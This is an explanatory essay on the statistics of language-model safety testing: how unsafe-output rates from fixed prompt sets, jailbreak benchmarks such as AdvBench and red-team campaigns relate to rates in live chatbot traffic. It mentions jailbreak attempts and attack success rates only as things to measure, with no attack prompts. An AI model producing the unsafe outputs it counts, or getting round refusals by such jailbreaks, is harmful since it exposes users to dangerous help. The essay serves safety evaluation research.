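# What controlled safety tests show about unsafe-output rates in live traffic: absolute rates and comparisons

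## What do absolute and comparative safety claims say?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them for safety before release and often afterwards. In a controlled safety test, an evaluator runs a model on a fixed list of inputs, labels each output safe or unsafe, and reports the unsafe fraction. Developers publish these fractions in the documents released with a new model, and researchers use them to rank models or to compare two ways of running the same model. Users send the model mostly ordinary requests, in proportions the test designer didn't choose, so the rate at which they receive unsafe outputs can differ from the fraction in the test. The test may or may not help to estimate that rate.

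Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts through a chat assistant and counts 30 unsafe outputs. She then runs the same prompts through a cheaper, compressed version of the model and counts 40. She might make an absolute claim, that 3% of the original assistant's outputs in live traffic are unsafe. Or she might make a comparative claim, that the compressed version produces unsafe outputs more often in live traffic than the original does.

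Both claims start from the same tally, but they concern different target quantities, meaning the exact population figures that an analyst wants to estimate (statisticians say "estimands"). The absolute claim is about $r_A$ alone, the unsafe fraction of outputs in use under the original condition. The comparative claim is about the difference $r_B - r_A$ or the ratio $r_B / r_A$, where $r_B$ is the unsafe fraction under compression. Rates of 3% and 4% have the same ratio as rates of 3 and 4 per 100,000, but an operator would respond to them very differently. *HERO* (2026), a method for evaluating generative models using historical data, makes the same distinction, with one use case for the defect rate of a single model and another for the difference between two models on the same prompts.

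*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. In its hypothetical example, two methods of jailbreaking (wording prompts so that a model drops its refusals) succeed in 65% and 40% of attempts on a given system. The claim that the first method had the higher success rate in those attempts is descriptive and indisputable. The claim that the result extends to a wider population of attacks is inferential. The claim that the first method is "superior" is evaluative, and it also depends on whether the success rate captures what anyone means by superiority. In the compression example, "30 of 1,000" is descriptive and "3% in use" is inferential.

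A single score can estimate more than one thing. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Estimating safety in live traffic takes a further step, because the questions users ask differ even from that larger universe.

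### The terms of a claim

A test's prompt set is its fixed list of inputs. Live traffic is the stream of requests that real users and programs send to a deployed system, and the traffic mix is the share of each kind of request in that stream. A claim about live traffic should also specify which traffic it covers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, measure misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. For most of their measurements, they use only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they leave out business accounts, requests from other companies' software and the coding product Codex, so their rates best describe the remaining traffic.

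A serving condition is how an operator runs a given model. It includes the numerical precision, the number of requests the hardware processes together (the batch size), the low-level software that does the calculations, the settings that control word choice, the standing instructions in the system prompt, and any filters. These conditions can differ between testing and live use even when the prompts are identical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, reports tests without system-level safeguards, whereas in production OpenAI adds classifiers that make harmful help much harder to obtain. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, deliberately varies the batch size and describes his evidence as stronger for comparative claims than for absolute rates in deployment.

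An unsafe output is a response that breaks a stated safety rule. The scorer that labels responses can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish ideal application of the safety rule, which can be thought of as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates policy, from the imperfect judge a study actually uses. They also note that a rule can be perfectly precise and still useless, such as one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A rate of unsafe outputs depends on the rule used, so a claim that gives the rate without the rule is incomplete.

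### Unsafe outputs and harm

An unsafe output does not necessarily cause harm. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of regular language model users, one participant recalled that a model had recommended ethanol to sterilize live frogs. Following the advice would have killed the frogs, but the participant evidently knew it was wrong.

Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a prominent definition in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The paper measures a decision's expected harm as the average of $\max\{0, Y_0 - Y_1\}$, where $Y_1$ is the outcome under that decision and $Y_0$ is the outcome under some default. For an unsafe output, the natural default is a refusal. If the user would otherwise have found the same dangerous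 instructions with a minute's searching, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ may be equal. In that case the output has made nobody worse off, although it still breaks the rule.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) estimate what copyright failures could cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright prompts (0.6%) by the share of queries that look like jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2%), the platform's yearly queries (3.6 million) and the mean damages (about 31,600 dollars). The result is roughly 10,000 dollars a year, which they offer only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Of the five factors, the failure rate is the only one that comes from a safety test, while the others describe users, courts and the size of the business.

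*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) instead treats the harm of text as a function of the text alone, so the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. This is a sensible convention for labelling because a scorer can work from the output without tracing its consequences, but it describes the damage in the frog example poorly. The paper itself rejects the convention for actions. A command to delete a user's account contains no harmful wording, and whether it is safe depends on whether the person in charge granted the authority to delete. A scorer may therefore need to know about permissions before labelling the actions of AI agents, which act through software tools.

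### Choosing a denominator

An absolute rate is a fraction, and its value depends on which denominator is chosen. Suppose that in one week, 1,000 people hold 4,000 conversations with a small service. They send 16,000 prompts and receive 20,000 responses, because they sometimes ask the system to try again. Ten responses are unsafe, each to a different prompt, and they occur in eight conversations held by five people.

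| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10 of 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Prompts | 10 of 16,000 | 0.0625% |
| Conversations | 8 of 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Users active in the week | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |

The highest of the four rates is ten times the lowest, and all four are correct. The rate per user also depends on the length of the period. If the same 1,000 people stay for four weeks and unsafe responses reach five new people each week, the rate per user over those four weeks is 2%, while the rate per response stays the same.

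Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, it reports 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count signs of distress or attachment, not unsafe replies from the model. For suicide, OpenAI gives 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these two figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the ratio between them has no clear meaning.

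A count of incidents with no denominator is even less informative. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash, so more reports don't show that its cars are more dangerous. A comparison has to account for mileage, and even then it depends on which roads the cars drove and in what conditions. Similarly, a chatbot with more users will accumulate more incidents at the same underlying rate.

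A model's failure rate in a test also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as passing only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting unsafe help, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, so the same model would have a 1% failure rate per attempt and a 63% failure rate per 100 attempts. Real attackers learn from one attempt to the next, so independence is a simplification.

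### The rate as a weighted sum

Once the denominator is fixed, an absolute rate depends on how the model behaves with each kind of prompt and on how common each kind is. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts of kind $k$ in some population, and $r_k$ the unsafe-output rate for that kind. The rate in the whole population is then

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k .$$

This accounting identity holds exactly for any population, as long as each prompt belongs to only one kind and the shares use the same denominator as the rates. Sorting by prompt is safer than sorting by output, because a prompt and its output can fall into different categories. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, notes among its limitations that a prompt from the defamation category can draw a response that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime.

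Suppose a model gives unsafe outputs to 10% of requests for dangerous instructions and to 0.01% of all other requests. If 90% of the prompts in a test ask for dangerous instructions, the test rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.01%, or about 9%. In live traffic, perhaps one request in a thousand asks for dangerous instructions, so the live rate is 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.02%. The overall rates differ by a factor of 450, even though the model's rate for each kind of request is the same in both settings. Ordinary requests produce about half of the unsafe outputs in live traffic but almost none of those in the test.

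In practice, unsafe-response rates differ widely between types of harm. In the audio-input tests of *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that perceive the world from the wearer's point of view, Gemini-3-flash's unsafe-response rate was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. The gap between the two is 45.4 points, so the overall rate would change substantially if the benchmark had more prompts of one type and fewer of the other.

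Most tests set the share of each kind of prompt without discussing it. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), on a method for making a model's outputs safer, gives the standard formula, which divides the number of unsafe labels across all prompts and repeated runs by the number of outputs. Every prompt counts equally, so the weight of each kind is the number of prompts of that kind in the set. This is a sound definition of the rate on the prompt set, but multiplying that rate by a volume of use can give a wrong estimate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) runs 90 prompts 100 times each per model, averages the failure rates across prompts, and multiplies that average by the number of queries to estimate the expected number of failures in deployment. The paper presents this as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under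 fixed conditions. A bigger concern than independence is that the estimate is right on average only if live queries fail at the same mean rate as those 90 prompts, which the calculation does not establish.

Yu and colleagues propose a correction similar to the weighted sum. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts, a ratio of about two. Self-harm requests made up 5 in 10,000 WildChat queries and hate requests 14 in 10,000, so the products are roughly 1 and 7 per 100,000. These figures are closer to live rates than the raw scores are. But Yu and colleagues count every response other than a refusal as a failure. They also assume that the model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the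 test's prompts, and that assumption needs separate justification.

### Why testers choose unrepresentative prompts

Adversarial prompt sets differ from live traffic by design, because testers fill them with inputs likely to make a model fail. Williams and colleagues call such inputs a "deliberately distorted slice" of what a model might receive, and they identify two purposes that evaluators tend to mix. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to occur in production, and adversarial sets are well suited to this. The other is to characterize misbehaviour, including how often it will happen after release. Adversarial sets are a poor basis for predicting that frequency.

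Safety tests distort the mix of live traffic partly because relevant messages are rare. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000, a tester sampling at random would have to go through about 10 million messages to collect 1,000 relevant ones. OpenAI instead assembled more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, selecting examples that were highly likely to draw an undesired response. Difficult examples also let a test measure improvement, which it can no longer do once every model passes nearly every item. OpenAI gives this as its reason for replacing earlier evaluations with conversations on which its existing models still fell short.

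Testers are also limited by what they can lawfully and practically obtain. MLCommons paid companies to write the prompts for *AILuminate* by hazard category, because user privacy and the nature of the prompts made it almost impossible to record them from real users without their knowledge.

Hard prompts are good at finding failures. A single unsafe output proves that the model can produce it, however rare the prompt, and gives engineers something to fix and retest. Hard prompts can also show whether a fix works beyond the attacks that led to it. For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. None of this requires the prompts to resemble live traffic. The system card warns that error rates on its difficult conversations do not represent average production traffic, and it presents earlier models' scores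 beside Astra's as evidence of relative performance.

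## What can a fixed prompt set show about the rate in live traffic?

To estimate a live rate from a fixed prompt set, an analyst has to generalize from the prompts to the larger population they came from, then transport the result to live traffic, which means carrying it over under stated assumptions about how the two populations are related. A longer prompt set makes the generalization more precise but doesn't justify the transport.

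Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which lets him apply ordinary sampling theory. Safety prompts are rarely drawn at random. People or models write them and someone decides which to keep, so the super-population is the set of prompts that process would produce if it continued. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats generalizing to more items made by the same rule as one inference, and requires separate support for any claim about use. The cases that arise in use must match the distribution, variety and grouping the analyst assumed, or the analyst needs an argument that covers the difference.

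### Bounds from the test itself

Suppose the prompts are independent draws and each has probability $p$ of producing an unsafe output. The probability of a clean result, with no unsafe outputs in $n$ prompts, is $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. Zero unsafe outputs in 520 requests gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.58%. Zero unsafe outputs in 2,100 requests gives an upper bound of 0.14%. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such 520-request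 tests would produce no unsafe outputs. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

The same reasoning applies when a test finds failures. The lower end of the exact 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as the test found. The upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. For 30 unsafe outputs in 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.3%. The usual shortcut uses the standard error $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the observed fraction, and gives nearly the same interval here. With no failures, however, the shortcut gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

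### Near-duplicate prompts

These bounds assume independent prompts, and real prompt sets often contain families of near-duplicates. Twenty rewordings of one request tell an evaluator less than twenty different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate:

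$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. When families differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for $m$, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, counts only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 prompts, or about nine prompts per behaviour. If $\rho$ is 0.1 (an assumed value), the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 289 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be about 34% wider. If every wording of a behaviour always got the same result, $\rho$ would be 1 and the test would amount to 58 observations. A test with no unsafe outputs would then give an upper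 bound of 5.0% instead of 0.57%.

For intermediate values of $\rho$, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary from family to family. Putting 289 into the exact formula gives about 1.0%, but Kaur treats this as a rough heuristic because the formula applies only to a whole number of independent trials.

The size of the correction varies between tests. Miller found that clustered standard errors were about three times as large as unclustered ones on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. The correction is small in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. A text-overlap check leaves 162 effectively unique queries out of 200, so an interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of about 1.11. All the redundant queries come from one of the four sources.

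Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a family. If an evaluator collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n},$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts and $V_{\text{answers}}$ measures the randomness of the model's answers to a given prompt. Increasing $K$ reduces only the second term. Running 90 prompts 100 times each therefore produces 9,000 outputs but still only 90 draws from the population of prompts.

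Developers' reports often omit what a reader would need to apply these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that the scorer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, so the 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but the model card doesn't give it. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted only the prompts with a harmful response, so there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none with the necessary information about dependence.

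### What a clean result is worth

An evaluator may also want to know how far a clean result should change her mind. Kaur sets up two hypotheses: the unsafe rate is $p_u$, or it is only a fraction $r$ of that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.07, so an evaluator who began with even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. When both rates are low, a clean result is likely under either one, so it provides little evidence about which is correct.

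If the evaluator wants $\Lambda_0$ to be no larger than some threshold $\tau$, she can solve for the number of prompts:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-r\,p_u)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)} .$$

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the rate. Kaur derives the threshold $\tau$ from how bad each error is. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of the higher rate are $O_0$, then $\tau = 1/(L O_0)$. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs $\tau = 0.01$.

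Kaur also calculates the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given unsafe rate would pass a test cleanly. The table gives this probability in percent.

| True unsafe rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01% | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
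| 0.001% | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure. The share of models with clean results that fail this often is a different number, because it also depends on how common such models are.

The paper's most practical result is a table of the claims a clean test can support. Its entries are numbers of prompts, with $r = 0.5$ for any claim that involves a shift in belief.

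| Claim | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence | any | any | any | any |
| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

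The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on a suite of that size supports every claim in the 1% column, the first two in the 0.1% column, and only the upper bound at lower rates. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as a practical maximum. Even with that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000, so other methods are needed for outputs that rare.

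The paper argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and its arithmetic supports its case for common failures, but one of its arguments needs care. When the higher rate, $p_u$, is 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one unsafe output. Both results favour the lower rate, because about five failures are expected at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. A single failure counts against the model only when $p_u$ is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only when $p_u$ is below about 0.13%.

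The calculation also applies to testers who adapt their attacks as they go, but it must treat the whole campaign as one test because each attempt depends on the last. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore poor evidence unless the tester also knows how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models.

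The main limitations Kaur states are that the mathematics is elementary, with a bound for zero events that goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and that the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The second limitation makes the table hard to use, because the evaluator has to guess the rate she is trying to learn in order to know which column applies. The upper bound doesn't require this guess, so it is the safest of these claims to publish.

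### Why a clean result bounds nothing about live traffic by itself

These results all concern the population that the test prompts came from. Kaur argues that they place no limit on the live rate unless the evaluator adds an assumption. Let $Q$ be the distribution of prompts in the test's population and $P$ the distribution in live traffic. Suppose the model gives unsafe outputs to exactly the prompts in a set $A$. The unsafe rate is then $Q(A)$ in the test's population and $P(A)$ in live traffic.

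A test of $n$ prompts produces no unsafe outputs with probability $(1-Q(A))^n$. If $Q(A)$ is one in a million, this probability is 99.95% for a test of 520 prompts. $Q$ does not restrict $P(A)$, so for any proposed limit on the live rate below 100%, some live distribution exceeds it without changing the test. If $Q(A)$ is zero, the test never produces an unsafe output, however many prompts it has. This would happen if the model failed on every request in Portuguese and the test's prompts were all in English.

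Nobody expects a commercial chatbot to behave so strangely, because experience with similar models suggests it won't. The clean count adds no evidence for that expectation. An evaluator who relies on the expectation should state it as an assumption, so that others can dispute it.

One assumption that does restore a bound is that no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely in live traffic as in the test's population. If $h(x)$ is the probability of an unsafe output on prompt $x$, then

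$$\sum_x P(x)h(x) \le C \sum_x Q(x)h(x).$$

With $C = 10$, an upper bound of 0.57% in the test's population becomes a valid but weak upper bound of 5.7% in live traffic. If the test contains only harmful requests, no finite $C$ works, because ordinary requests make up nearly all of live traffic and never occur in the test.

Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The study used both a word-based measure of similarity and a neural one. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the user queries. On two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were roughly as far from each other as from the chat data.

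These figures confirm that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, and their designers never meant them to. The figures don't show how much the unsafe-output rates differ, since two differently worded prompts can be equally likely to cause a failure. Kaur adds that they don't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks either, because no large public collection of attack traffic was available. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the stand-in for ordinary chat, is itself unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes it as evaluation sessions from April to August 2023, in which people probed and compared models and tended to open with adversarial or explicit prompts.

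Live traffic may not have a fixed distribution for a prompt set to match. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type next depends on the model's replies, the interface and the task at hand. An analyst can always write down a probability distribution over inputs, but future users need not follow it. The paper concludes that benchmark averages cannot be defended as guarantees when nobody can justify the link between test and use.

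### An example with three kinds of request

Suppose 99% of the requests to a chatbot are benign, 0.9% are borderline and 0.1% are harmful. The model gives unsafe outputs to 0.01% of benign requests, 0.5% of borderline ones and 10% of harmful ones. Later, the harmful share rises to 0.3% and the benign share falls to 98.8%, while the model stays the same.

| Kind of request | Unsafe rate | Share before | Unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests, before | Share after | Unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests, after |
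|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.01% | 99% | 9.9 | 98.8% | 9.9 |
| Borderline | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4.5 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| Harmful | 10% | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.3% | 30.0 |
| All | | 100% | 24.4 | 100% | 44.4 |

A test of harmful requests alone gives an unsafe-output rate of 10%, about 400 times the initial live rate of 24.4 per 100,000. After the traffic changes, the test still gives 10%, but the live rate has risen by more than 80% to 44.4 per 100,000. Running the test more often, or with more harmful prompts, would not reveal the increase.

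Benign requests account for about 40% of the unsafe outputs before the change, and a test that uses only harmful requests doesn't measure them. If an evaluator added 3,000 benign prompts and saw no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the benign rate. Since benign requests make up 99% of traffic, they could still contribute up to 99 unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests, four times the true total. The evaluator would need about 30,000 benign prompts with no failures to lower the bound to the actual benign rate of 0.01%.

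### Reweighting the test

An evaluator who knows the traffic mix can correct for the difference by weighting the test's rate for each kind of request by its share of live traffic, then adding the results. In the example, this gives a rate of 24.4 per 100,000. If the shares changed, the evaluator could recalculate the rate without another test, and the example's new shares would give 44.4 per 100,000.

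Yu and colleagues multiply each category's failure rate by its share of WildChat queries, which can greatly change how categories compare. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku had similar failure rates in two categories: it failed to refuse 19.4% of prompts about sexual content and 15.2% of those about violence and extremism. But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, while violence and extremism made up 0.79%. The products are about 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries, a tenfold difference. (A summary table in the paper assigns these two products to the wrong categories, which would make the estimate for violence larger than the share of queries about violence. The fuller appendix table agrees with the formula.) Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and intend only to show that even rough prevalence figures can change the interpretation of benchmark results.

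Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual prompts. Each test prompt $x_i$ gets a weight equal to its probability in live traffic divided by its probability in the test's population, and the estimated live rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If the weight depends only on the kind of request, this is the same as reweighting by category.

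The estimate is correct on average, but it can vary widely from one test to another. Suppose a test for the chatbot in the example has 400 benign, 300 borderline and 300 harmful prompts. Benign prompts are 40% of the test and 99% of live traffic, so each has a weight of about 2.5, while each harmful prompt has a weight of about 0.003. A single unsafe output on a benign prompt adds about 248 per 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the true live rate of 24.4. If benign prompts fail 0.01% of the time, there is a 96% chance that none of the 400 fails. The estimate then averages about 14.5 per 100,000 because it includes no benign failures. In the other 4% of tests it is above 240, so a test is unlikely to give an estimate near the true rate.

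An evaluator rarely knows the probability of an individual prompt, so she has to estimate the weights too. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) aims to predict performance on a new benchmark without running it. It trains one statistical model on the prompts of an existing benchmark and another on the target prompts, then uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign as the weight. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines weights with a machine-learning model's predictions of the ratings for both the test population and the target. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it is accurate if either the weights or the predictions are right, though it can be inaccurate if both are wrong.

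### Where reweighting fails

The shares are often uncertain. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of its user messages, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. The LMSYS figure comes from *WildChat* (2024), which checked a random sample of only 1,000 examples. A second detector gave substantially different results on ShareChat, so the estimated share depends on the detector as well as the users. If the harmful share in the three-part example were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the benign share again reduced to match, the live rate would be 34.4 per 100,000 instead of 24.4.

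WildChat is a doubtful guide to other companies' traffic because its conversations came from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to GPT models on the website Hugging Face. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, and it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. According to *RAW* (2026), the public version of WildChat's larger successor, WildChat-4.8M, leaves out content that moderation tools flagged, while a restricted version keeps it. An analyst who used the public version to estimate the share of harmful requests would therefore miss many of them. A company can measure its own traffic mix more directly, and Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against production counts, but outside evaluators seldom have that access.

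Reweighting also cannot supply a rate for a kind of request that the test never included. Medical researchers face the same problem when they extend a trial's results to a target population, so they require every type of patient in that population to have had some chance of entering the trial, a condition they call positivity. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) notes that if some type had no chance, researchers need additional assumptions or a narrower target population. Without additional assumptions, the unsafe rate for a missing kind of request could be anything from 0 to 100%. If that kind makes up 0.5% of traffic, it could produce as many as 500 unsafe outputs per 100,000 total requests. Long conversations are likely to be missing, since Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed use only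 isolated, single-turn exchanges. An evaluator using a single-turn test could limit her claim to the first reply in a conversation.

Even if a test covers every category in the right shares, its prompts within a category may differ from those in live traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to write 25 rewordings of each harmful query in a set, then estimated the probability of a harmful output for each version. Rewording alone could change that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a category's failure rate depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. In the three-part example, if live users' phrasing made 30% of harmful requests succeed instead of 10%, the live rate would be 44.4 per 100,000, the same as if the number of harmful requests had tripled. If their phrasing were blunter and only 1% succeeded, the rate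 would be 15.4 per 100,000.

Finer categories reduce this problem because prompts within a narrow category are more alike. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as operational planning and role-play. But for each new category, an evaluator must estimate its share of live traffic and have enough test prompts to measure its failure rate. If 300 harmful prompts are divided equally among ten categories, each has only 30, and a category with no failures still has an upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate.

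## Why are differences between serving conditions easier to support?

To estimate an absolute live rate, an analyst needs the model's failure rate for every kind of request. To estimate the difference between two serving conditions, she needs only the amount by which each of those rates changes. Let $r_{A,k}$ and $r_{B,k}$ be the unsafe-output rates for requests of kind $k$ under conditions A and B, with $w_k$ again standing for that kind's share of live traffic. If both conditions face the same traffic, then

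$$r_B - r_A = \sum_k w_k r_{B,k} - \sum_k w_k r_{A,k} = \sum_k w_k d_k , \qquad d_k = r_{B,k} - r_{A,k}.$$

The difference in live unsafe-output rates between conditions A and B is the sum of the differences for each kind of request, weighted by that kind's share of traffic. Calculating it from those differences doesn't require the baseline rates $r_{A,k}$. Suppose B adds two percentage points to the unsafe-output rate for harmful requests, which are 0.1% of traffic, and changes nothing else. B then adds 2 unsafe outputs per 100,000 requests, whether the rate for harmful requests under A is 10% or 30%.

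This helps because prompt sets often get the baseline wrong. Suppose a test gives rates of 10% and 12% for harmful requests, but real users phrase their requests more effectively and the true rates are 30% and 32%. The test's absolute rates are far too low, but its two-point difference is correct. Some scorer errors cancel in a similar way. The baseline error cancels only if B still adds two points at the higher rates. If B instead multiplies every rate by 1.2, the true rates are 30% and 36%, and the test's difference is a third of the true one.

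*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes the same advantage for medical trials. An analyst who applies a trial's outcome rates to a target population needs data on every patient characteristic that affects the outcome and differs between the trial and that population. If she instead applies the treatment's effect, measured as a difference, she needs data on only those characteristics that also change the effect. In one of the paper's simulations, four of the six characteristics that affect the outcome differ between the populations. Only two of those four also change the treatment's effect, so applying the difference requires data on two characteristics instead of four.

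That simulation has a continuous outcome. The smaller set of characteristics is less certain to be enough for yes-or-no outcomes such as safe or unsafe, because a rate must stay between 0 and 100%, so the possible size of a change depends on the starting rate. In their summary of effect measures, Colnet and colleagues list the larger set for differences in yes-or-no outcomes. The smaller set is enough only if the effect doesn't depend on the starting rate. A safety analyst might reasonably believe this about some characteristics of a request but not others. The language of a request, for example, could strongly affect how often the model fails without affecting how much a change of batch size alters that rate.

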